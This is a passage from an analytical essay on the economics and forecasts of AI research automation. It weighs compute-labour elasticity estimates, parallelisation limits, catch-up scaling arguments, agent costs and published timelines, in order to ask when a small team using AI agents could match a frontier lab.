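Researchers may need experiments close to the size of the leading models, so Whitfill and Wu's second version replaces K with the number of such experiments a company can afford. Leading models grew so fast that the price of one near-frontier experiment rose faster than wages, even as each unit of compute got cheaper. The estimated elasticity was −0.10. A negative elasticity is impossible in their model, but the estimate is statistically indistinguishable from zero, which corresponds to the fixed recipe.

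The disagreement therefore depends on whether useful experiments must grow with the frontier. They may not have to for a team aiming at a fixed level, since the model it wants to match stays the same size. A team aiming at parity with the frontier probably does need larger experiments each year. If so, each estimate may better describe a different target, though nobody has tested this.

The data aren't enough to tell which version is right. Whitfill and Wu had 27 data points and no yearly figures for research compute. A press report put OpenAI's research compute in 2024 at a third of its training compute, and they applied that ratio to every company and year. This amounts to assuming that the number of near-frontier experiments never changed, and they warn that it could make the second estimate badly wrong. When they priced compute differently, the first estimate fell to 0.89, just below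 the dividing line of 1, which is still within the margin of error.

*The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement* (Cunningham, Althoff and colleagues, 2026), whose nine authors include Whitfill and Wu, calls these findings inconclusive. It also cites an estimate that final training runs took only 10% of OpenAI's research and development compute in 2024, with experiments taking the rest. That is far from one part research to three parts training. A constant error in the ratio would not affect the elasticity, but a ratio that changed over the years would.

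A lab could measure the elasticity directly by giving its teams randomly chosen amounts of labour and compute. Cunningham and colleagues acknowledge that this would be expensive and suggest varying the amount of AI labour instead. Asking managers how much faster they would progress with twice the researchers, twice the compute, or both would be cheaper still.

Newer models mostly assume an elasticity of substitution rather than estimate one. Tadepalli's *Efficiency vs Capability in the Intelligence Explosion* (2026) uses 0.61, taken from an Epoch AI model of automation, and also tries values from 0 to 0.83. Similar models use 0.5 to 0.67, based on evidence about capital and labour in the wider economy. *Preparing for the Intelligence Explosion* (2025) assumes an elasticity of 1 for technological research in general and gives labour a weight of 0.7, because labour makes up about 70% of research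 spending. With that weight, a lab with the same labour as a team but ten times the compute would produce only about twice the team's output.

### What one expert is worth

Tadepalli's 0.61 describes how well research tasks can replace one another. Suppose agents can do a share s of the tasks and only experts can do the rest. Even with unlimited agents, L experts can do at most the work of

L / (1 − s)^(1/(1 − elasticity))

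experts without agents. At an elasticity of 0.61, one expert can do the work of about six when agents handle half the tasks, and of about 370 when they handle 90%. A team with no experts produces nothing until agents can do every task. In reality, novices could probably do some of the remaining tasks badly, so this exaggerates the difference. But it shows how agents could let a single researcher direct a project like Mirendil's long before they could replace that researcher.

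These figures are upper limits because they assume unlimited compute for running agents. With a fixed number of chips, automating more tasks spreads the same agents over more work. Tadepalli also simulated whether AI research could keep accelerating without more chips or people. In 80% of the simulations, acceleration was limited more by how fast agents come to do more work per chip than by how fast they learn new tasks.

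### What lab researchers expected

Forethought's *Could Advanced AI Accelerate the Pace of AI Progress?* (2025) reports interviews with five current or former researchers at leading AI companies. Forethought asked them to imagine each employee replaced by 30 digital copies that thought 30 times as fast as a person. The company would have 900 times as much labour, but its compute for experiments and training would keep growing at the usual rate.

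They guessed that AI progress would be 2 to 20 times as fast, and most thought the time needed to run experiments would be the main limit. One said a shortage of chips was already delaying experiments. If the two inputs start equal and have equal weights, 900 times the labour multiplies output by 2 at an elasticity of 0.5 and by 20 at about 0.93, so all the guesses would correspond to an elasticity below 1. This translation is rough, because progress could also slow as ideas get harder to find.

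The researchers disagreed about how much more they could learn from the same compute. One thought people already choose experiments about as well as noisy results allow. Another expected to save a lot of compute if nobody ran experiments that turned out to address the wrong question. The researchers expected bigger gains for small experiments, which mostly take time to code, than for large ones, which teams have usually debugged at a smaller scale first. But some methods don't work at a small scale. For example, training on human ratings may not improve GPT-2 even though it works on GPT-3.

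One researcher said a shortage of talent limits fine-tuning more than a shortage of compute does. If that is still true, agents would help a small team most when it adapts someone else's model, as Arcee did before training its own.

Forethought interviewed the five people in March 2024, before agents could do much of this work, and found them all through its own contacts. It thinks their views best represent researchers who expect fairly fast progress.

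### Limits on parallel work

More agents may also add less than the formula implies. In *Even after R&D is automated, parallelization constraints could delay a technological singularity* (Trammell, 2026), Epoch AI's head of economics points out that a second research team doing the same work as the first only repeats its findings, whereas a second factory doubles the output of goods.

Some research also has to happen in sequence. If a project needs six training runs of a month each, and each builds on the last, it takes six months however many agents work on it. Faster chips would shorten the project, but adding more chips would not. Agents also have to divide the work, learn from one another's results and combine what they find. Copies of one model tend to have the same biases, so many of them may pursue the same bad idea. Trammell suggests that a hundred Einsteins might have taken longer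 to advance quantum mechanics than one Einstein and one Bohr.

However, agents may be easier to coordinate than people, since they can share code and experiment logs without years of training. Trammell expects that replacing human researchers with machines will bring a large one-time increase in how many can usefully work together. After that, progress may depend on how quickly coordination tools improve.

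A limit on how many agents can usefully work on one problem could help small teams compete. If the limit is 100, a lab with 1,000 agents solves the problem no faster than a team with 100, though it can work on ten such problems at once. But frontier labs also build tools for coordinating agents, and could put small teams at a disadvantage by keeping the best tools to themselves. Trammell proposes giving increasing numbers of agents a fixed time to work on a task such as the NanoGPT speedrun, to find the number at which extra agents start to duplicate work.

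Limits on parallel work matter even more if AI research begins to accelerate itself, because a lab with more compute could then pull further ahead. Cunningham and colleagues estimate that self-acceleration would require each one-point rise on the Epoch Capabilities Index to make AI research at least 15% more productive. Their rough figure for the period since coding agents appeared is 9%, though it seems to be rising. Trammell argues that even with strong enough feedback, research would accelerate more slowly, or stop accelerating, if coordination tools didn't keep up with the number of agents.

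### The case that low-budget models catch up

So far, compute has looked like the reason a small team can't reach parity. Gundlach, Lynch and Thompson (2025), in *Meek Models Shall Inherit the Earth*, argue that it will matter less over time, because each increase in compute improves a model less than the one before. They use a published scaling law, a formula that predicts a model's loss from its effective training compute C:

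loss = 1.7 + 1070 × C^(−0.155)

More compute brings the loss closer to 1.7 but never below it. Gundlach and colleagues compare two developers that each start with $1,000. Every year, better chips give both developers 1.4 times as much compute per dollar, and better algorithms make that compute 2.8 times as effective. One developer also multiplies its budget by about 3.6 each year, while the developer with the "meek" model keeps spending $1,000.

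At first the developer that spends more pulls ahead, and the gap in loss peaks at about 0.20 after a little over three years. By year ten the gap has shrunk to about 0.09, even though that developer now spends roughly $340 million and the other still spends $1,000. With an older scaling law, the gap takes about ten years to peak, so the timing depends heavily on which scaling law is right.

The evidence so far is mixed. Gundlach and colleagues found that cheap-to-run models were catching up with the best ones on a general knowledge test. But those models can benefit from their developers' large training budgets, so their success is weak evidence about small developers. When the researchers compared models by size, a rough proxy for training compute, the gap looked constant or growing. They are also unsure whether the argument holds for reinforcement learning or for data that models generate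 themselves, since models can learn skills from both that human text doesn't contain.

A small gap in loss can also correspond to a large gap in ability. *Two AI Metrics Diverged* (Fogelson, Brown and colleagues, 2026), from the same research group, shows that this gap always closes in the long run on measures with a maximum, such as a test scored out of 100, but can last or grow on measures without one, such as METR's time horizon.

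For example, suppose one model makes a mistake on 0.1% of steps and another on 0.01%. On tasks of ten steps, they succeed 99.0% and 99.9% of the time, so a benchmark would barely separate them. But the number of steps a model can complete with a 50% chance of success is about

0.69 / error rate per step

That is about 690 steps for the first model and 6,900 for the second. An agent that can finish a job ten times longer may be worth far more to its users, even though the test scores are almost equal.

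Both results fit the idea that reaching a fixed level of capability is easier than matching the best model. A fixed level is like the maximum score on a test, so a team that keeps benefiting from better chips and algorithms should eventually reach it. Fogelson and colleagues think the same may hold for some dangerous capabilities. Matching the best model is especially hard where only the best model wins, because even a small lead can decide the outcome. Fogelson and colleagues add that a low-budget model may fall further behind for a long time before it catches up.

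The catching-up argument also depends on assumptions about skill. Gundlach and colleagues assume that both developers get every improvement in algorithms at the same time, as if a small team could use any new method as soon as a lab did. When Owen and Bye gave an agent the SDPO paper, the agent still fell short of the published result. Labs can also keep methods secret, as Fogelson and colleagues acknowledge, which would slow the catching up. A team without those methods has to do the research itself, so it faces the limits on compute and labour that the production function describes.

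### Access to agents and what they cost

Agents can be scarce too, because they cost money and frontier labs decide who gets the best ones. At customer prices, the median OpenAI researcher's agent use in mid-August would cost just over $600 a day, or about $150,000 a year. At October's rate, it would cost four times as much.

A team that budgets for the median user may run out of money, because a few people use far more than the rest. In August, the top tenth of OpenAI's researchers each used more than $7,000 a day. Fortune (2026) suggests that a few researchers are comfortable directing many agents while most use them sparingly. If nine members of a team of ten spend $600 a day and the tenth spends $7,000, the team's yearly bill is $3.1 million, about twice what it would be if everyone spent $600.

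Waiting makes the same work cheaper. Tadepalli cites an estimate that the computation needed for a fixed score on a test of graduate-level science has fallen each year to about a third of the previous year's level, not counting better chips. If agents followed that trend and prices followed costs, work that cost $150,000 in August 2026 would cost less than $50,000 a year later. The estimate comes from a small set of open models and may not apply to long research tasks. Falling prices help much less when a team is aiming at parity, because it needs the newest agents.

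Teams can't buy access to some agents at any price. Labs keep some models unreleased and may limit what customers can do with the others, as Anthropic did with Fable 5. Fogelson and colleagues warn that if more compute keeps bringing valuable new abilities, the companies that own the compute may be able to dictate how everyone else uses their models.

A team can avoid such restrictions by running an open model on its own chips. But the resulting agent may be weaker than the best closed ones, and the chips running it are unavailable for experiments.

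## Forecasts of when a small team could match a frontier lab

Chips and AI agents with a given level of performance get cheaper each year, so a small team may eventually be able to do what only a frontier lab can do today. Few people seem to have forecast when this will happen. A search of Metaculus, a site where people forecast future events, found no question about it, though one may exist there or elsewhere. Most published forecasts are about when frontier labs will automate their own research.

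A direct question would have to specify the team, the budget and the target. If the target is a fixed level of capability, the question could be when ten people who have never trained a language model will match GPT-4, using agents anyone can buy, $10 million and no outputs from a stronger model. These conditions matter because experienced people may already have passed GPT-4's level. Arcee's model outscored DeepSeek-R1 on hard science questions, but Arcee spent $20 million and used stronger models to write some of its training examples. If the target is parity with frontier labs, the question would also have to specify how many months behind still counts as a match.

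### How quickly a fixed level gets cheaper

Better algorithms let later teams reach the same capability with less compute. If the compute needed falls by a factor of r each year, a fall by a factor of F takes

ln F / ln r years

Hyperdimensional cites an estimate by Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, that human researchers make an individual lab's compute about four times as effective each year. At that rate, a hundredfold fall takes 3.3 years. Other rates give quite different dates:

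| Compute needed falls each year by | Time for a hundredfold fall |
|---|---|
| 3 times | 4.2 years |
| 4 times | 3.3 years |
| 6 times | 2.6 years |
| 16 times | 1.7 years |

Gundlach and colleagues' figure of 2.8 is close to the slowest rate in the table. They assumed a 1.4-fold gain each year from better chips. Combined with Amodei's estimate, that gain would cut the cost of reaching a fixed level of capability by a factor of 5.6 a year. Even at a rate of 16, far above any of these figures, the cost of a training run that is $100 million at the end of 2026 would not fall to $1 million until the second half of 2028.

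A small team may not get the full benefit, because Amodei's estimate describes labs that keep many of their methods private. If every method became public a year late, the hundredfold fall would come a year late. If the public methods gave only a twofold gain each year, the hundredfold fall would take 6.6 years.

These rates measure chips, not people. A cheaper run still needs somebody who can tell when it has gone wrong, so the team can succeed only at the later of two dates:

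max(date the compute is affordable, date the skill is available)

If a small team can afford the compute in 2030 and agents can supply the missing skill in 2028, the team could match a frontier lab in 2030. If agents can't supply the skill until 2033, the date moves to 2033, and cheaper chips wouldn't bring it forward.

Cheaper compute also changes how much skill a team needs. A team with $20 million might afford one $20 million run now, but a hundred such runs if the price fell to a hundredth, so it could learn from failures much as agents do in benchmarks. But some methods that save compute are harder to use. For example, the routing that saved compute in Arcee's model broke during training. I know of no published estimate of how the skill needed to reach a fixed level of capability changes from year to year.

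### OpenAI's target and Clark's forecast

OpenAI's target of an automated AI researcher by March 2028 is the closest thing to a date for when AI agents could supply the expertise. According to Fortune, this system could set its own research questions, which the research intern can't be relied on to do.

OpenAI may not meet this target. Even if it does, a small team could use the system to match a frontier lab only if OpenAI sold it at a price the team could afford. The system would also have to work without OpenAI's internal code and documents, and under the supervision of people much less experienced than OpenAI's researchers.

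Jack Clark, a co-founder of Anthropic, estimates in *Automating AI Research* that there is about a 60% chance that a frontier model will be able to train its own successor without human help by the end of 2028. His estimate for 2027 is 30%.

Clark argues that AI advances mostly through unglamorous engineering, in which a team enlarges a working system, fixes what breaks and enlarges it again. Agents are quickly getting better at the parts of this work. On the hardest tasks in CORE-Bench, which asks agents to run the code behind a research paper and answer questions about the results, the best score rose from 21.5% in September 2024 to 95.5% in December 2025. In an Anthropic test that asks models to speed up a small training program, Claude Opus 4 made it 2.9 times as fast in May 2025, and Claude Mythos Preview made it 52 times as fast in April 2026. A person would need four to eight hours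 to make the program four times as fast.

If Clark is right about how AI advances, models could improve their successors without radical ideas, though more slowly than with them. He gives 2027 a lower chance because he thinks some creativity is necessary and has seen little of it in models. For example, mathematicians who used a Gemini model on about 700 open problems got 13 solutions and considered one interesting. If no model has trained its successor by the end of 2028, he expects to conclude that current methods lack something fundamental.

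Both of Clark's examples give the agent working code and a clear measure of success, the conditions in which agents have done best. He also concludes that AI may already be able to automate all of AI engineering. That is hard to reconcile with OpenAI's later finding that its agents succeeded at only 35% of attempted training launches.

His forecast for smaller models is more relevant to a small team. Within a year or two, he expects to see a model train its successor from start to finish, at least below the frontier, because frontier models cost more and take many people's hard work. This would be strong evidence that agents can reach some fixed level without experts. But the demonstration would probably come from a team that knew its chips and software well, and other teams would need the agent, the compute and a method that worked on their own machines. If each of those three had a 70%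 chance, a figure I made up, a 60% chance of the demonstration would become

0.6 × 0.7³ ≈ 21%

for the small team.

### The AI Futures Project's dates

The most detailed forecasts come from the AI Futures Project, which wrote *AI 2027*, a 2025 scenario in which AI research rapidly automates itself. One of its milestones is the Automated Coder, an AI so useful that the leading AI company would rather lose all its human software engineers than stop using AI for coding. The project's *Q1 2026 Timelines Update* (2026) reports that in April Daniel Kokotajlo moved his median date for this milestone from late 2029 to mid-2028.

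In August, the AI Futures Project explained a simple way to estimate the date. Let u be how many times as fast engineers work with AI, and assume that the gain, u − 1, doubles every d months. The time until they work U times as fast is

d × log₂((U − 1) / (u − 1)) months

Kokotajlo estimated a current speedup (u) of 2, a doubling time for the gain (d) of 5 months, and a required speedup (U) of 20, which gives about 21 months, or May 2028. Based on METR's second developer trial, he thought the lowest plausible value for u was roughly 1.04. That value gives about 44 months, or spring 2030. The date therefore depends less on how much AI helps today than on whether the gain keeps doubling until engineers are 20 times as fast, which nobody has observed.

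The group also extrapolated METR's time horizons and the revenue of the leading AI company. All three methods gave similar dates, which made Kokotajlo slightly more confident. But he chose the main inputs himself, and the group acknowledges that its members may have unconsciously picked values that fit their existing views.

METR's report on Anthropic then changed the forecasts considerably. Lifland, Halstead and colleagues (2026), in *Q3.5 Timelines Update*, now expect a Superhuman AI Researcher at some point in 2027, provided nobody deliberately slows development. A company with this AI would do better to keep only its AI researchers than to employ the world's best human researchers without AI. Such a system would presumably also meet the definition of an Automated Coder. Their methods give these dates:

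| Method | Superhuman AI Researcher |
|---|---|
| Extend the recent trend in AI's research taste | July or September 2027 |
| Extend employees' estimates of their own productivity | Mid-2028 |
| Extend Anthropic's figures on how much work it automates | Late 2027 |
| Extend the growth in AI's benefit per point on the Epoch Capabilities Index | July or December 2027 |
| Run the group's full model, keeping only simulations that match METR's estimate | February 2027 |

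The similar dates are weaker evidence than they look, because the methods rely heavily on Anthropic's data or METR's reading of it. Lorica (2026), in *AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI*, points out that much of METR's evidence comes from tasks with clear answers. METR also found a smaller speed-up, 1.4-fold, when it included other labs' models. If AI caused 80% of that speed-up, it made progress about 1.3 times as fast, not 1.7 times as Lifland and colleagues assumed.

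Research taste matters most in these forecasts, and a team without experts lacks it. In August, the AI Futures Project cited preliminary results from P-Zero Research in which Claude Opus 5 matched human experts at research taste. But those tasks had checkable answers, and the agents in Kirgis and colleagues' study went wrong on questions without them.

### Why others expect less

Nathan Lambert, who interviewed Arcee's leaders for Interconnects, agrees that engineering will change enormously. In *I expect rapid progress but not towards general superintelligence* (2026), he expects models to be superhuman at programming large groups of chips within a few years. Training speed and the cost per answer are easy to measure, so agents can keep optimising both until they approach the hardware's limits. But he doesn't expect this to make the models dramatically different in nature. He suspects researchers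 at the labs see agents taking over their engineering and assume the rest of their job will follow.

Lambert thinks agents could plausibly automate pre-training research within two or three years, at least the choice of architecture and data for the current kind of model. That would help a small team aiming for a fixed level of capability, since small teams such as Arcee now have to borrow or buy this expertise. He also expects good ideas to become much more valuable relative to good execution. If so, a team trying to match a frontier lab would still need people with better ideas than most.

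Naam objects to using benchmarks to forecast real work at all. By his calculation, the original *AI 2027* scenario overestimated the length of task that agents can do reliably in the labs by more than a hundred times. A gap that large need not last. Naam cites a rule of thumb that the 80% time horizon doubles with every five points on the Epoch Capabilities Index. At Epoch AI's estimate of 14 points a year, the horizon doubles 2.8 times a year, so real work at OpenAI would close its 33-fold gap in about 1.8 years:

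log₂(33) / 2.8 ≈ 1.8

Naam's more serious objection is that agents aren't improving as fast at real work. Between June and October, the length of task that OpenAI's agents could complete 80% of the time grew much more slowly than the benchmark trend predicts. But this measure doesn't reflect gains at lower success rates. The share of four-to-eight-hour tasks that the agents finished on their own, for example, nearly tripled to 35%. Those gains are valuable to a lab whose experts can fix failed attempts. A team without experts needs reliability, so Naam's measure is probably the better guide to what agents could do for it.

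Cunningham and colleagues doubt that the labs' progress is already feeding on itself. Over a year of 14 points on the Epoch index, the difference between the 15% gain per point that this would take and their estimate of 9% adds up:

1.15¹⁴ ≈ 7.1 and 1.09¹⁴ ≈ 3.3

Research would have to become about seven times as productive in a year, but at the current rate it becomes about three times as productive. Lifland and colleagues think the benefit per point has recently been growing, and their forecast extends that growth. They therefore disagree with Cunningham and colleagues mainly about whether the growth will continue, and a few months of data from one company aren't enough to settle that.

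### Faster labs make parity harder

If AI agents speed up AI research, the labs that own the best agents will benefit first. Suppose a small team is a year behind the leader, or 14 points on the Epoch index. If the leader doubles its pace for a year and the team doesn't, the gap grows to 28 points, or two years of progress at the team's pace. Early automation of research may therefore help a small team reach a fixed level of capability sooner but delay the point at which it matches the leader, if it ever does.

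When a small team could catch up also depends on what it can learn from the leading labs, and Anthropic kept most of the evidence about its own speed-up out of METR's report. Lifland and colleagues warn that theft could get around such secrecy. They think that if a lab trains a Superhuman AI Researcher soon, China could probably steal the training recipe and perhaps the model itself.

*AI 2027* forecast that Chinese AI would be about six months behind the leading American company in mid-2026. The AI Futures Project now considers this basically right, citing an estimate that the gap is about seven months. Because China has many experienced engineers, this gap shows how closely a well-staffed follower can keep up, but it is little evidence of how closely a small team could.

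The AI Futures Project's dates all assume that development goes as fast as technology allows. In September, Amodei called for the labs to slow down together. The Indian Express reports that OpenAI, Google DeepMind and SpaceXAI supported him, while Nvidia's chief executive and President Trump did not. A slowdown would give a small team more time to catch up but also delay the better agents the team was counting on.

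### How earlier forecasts turned out

Almost a year in advance, OpenAI publicly set a goal for September 2026 that Harvey (2025), in *Sam Altman Reveals OpenAI’s Plan to Fully Automate AI Researchers by 2028*, described as an "intern-level research assistant". On 6 September 2026, OpenAI announced that it had met the goal "according to our measurements". OpenAI met its date by its own definition, but it also collected the data and judged the result, so its success is modest evidence that the 2028 target is realistic. An outside group could judge that target more convincingly with a test agreed in advance.

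A self-assessment of *AI 2027* in August also estimated that reality was moving at 70 to 90% of the scenario's pace. At 75%, an Automated Coder would arrive in mid-2027, and Kokotajlo noted that 60% would mean early 2028. The assessment listed several misses, including that China had not brought its AI companies together into one national effort and that American labs were less secure than the scenario expected. The estimate left out some older predictions, including those about benchmarks in mid-2025.

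Other forecasters have underestimated AI on measurable tasks. In January 2026, Ajeya Cotra, who now works at METR, forecast that the longest 50% time horizon would be about 24 hours at the end of the year. In March, after METR estimated 12 hours for Claude Opus 4.6 (confidence interval 5.3 to 66 hours), she called her forecast far too conservative in *I underestimated AI capabilities (again)* (Cotra, 2026). According to Clark, she later thought that 100 hours by the end of 2026 was not unreasonable. METR can't reliably measure time horizons above 16 hours, so it may be impossible to tell which forecast was closer.

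Forecasts of how much AI would speed up research have also been too low, if METR is right about Anthropic. thezvi writes that the AI safety researcher Ryan Greenblatt had expected a speed-up of 1.15 to 1.3 times this year. The AI Futures Project's model gave less than a 4% chance of a speed-up of 1.7 times or more by November, even with Kokotajlo's inputs, the fastest of the group's. Lifland and colleagues haven't settled why the model was wrong, which is a reason to distrust the February 2027 date it now produces.

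These errors are consistent with Naam's, because forecasters can underestimate how fast benchmark scores rise and still overestimate how much of a researcher's job an agent can do. Predicting when a small team could match a frontier lab requires estimating both accurately.

The forecast dates have also been unstable. In August, Eli Lifland still thought his old median of 2030 for a superhuman coder looked better than the December 2028 date from his earlier model. By November, his median for a Superhuman AI Researcher had moved from about 2030 to 2027, according to *Quickly, There's No Time*. The blogger thezvi, who wrote that post, puts the chance of such a researcher arriving in 2027 at somewhat under 50% and thinks some forecasters are overreacting to METR's report. He argues that anyone who believed what OpenAI and Anthropic were already saying would have made much of this change months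 earlier.
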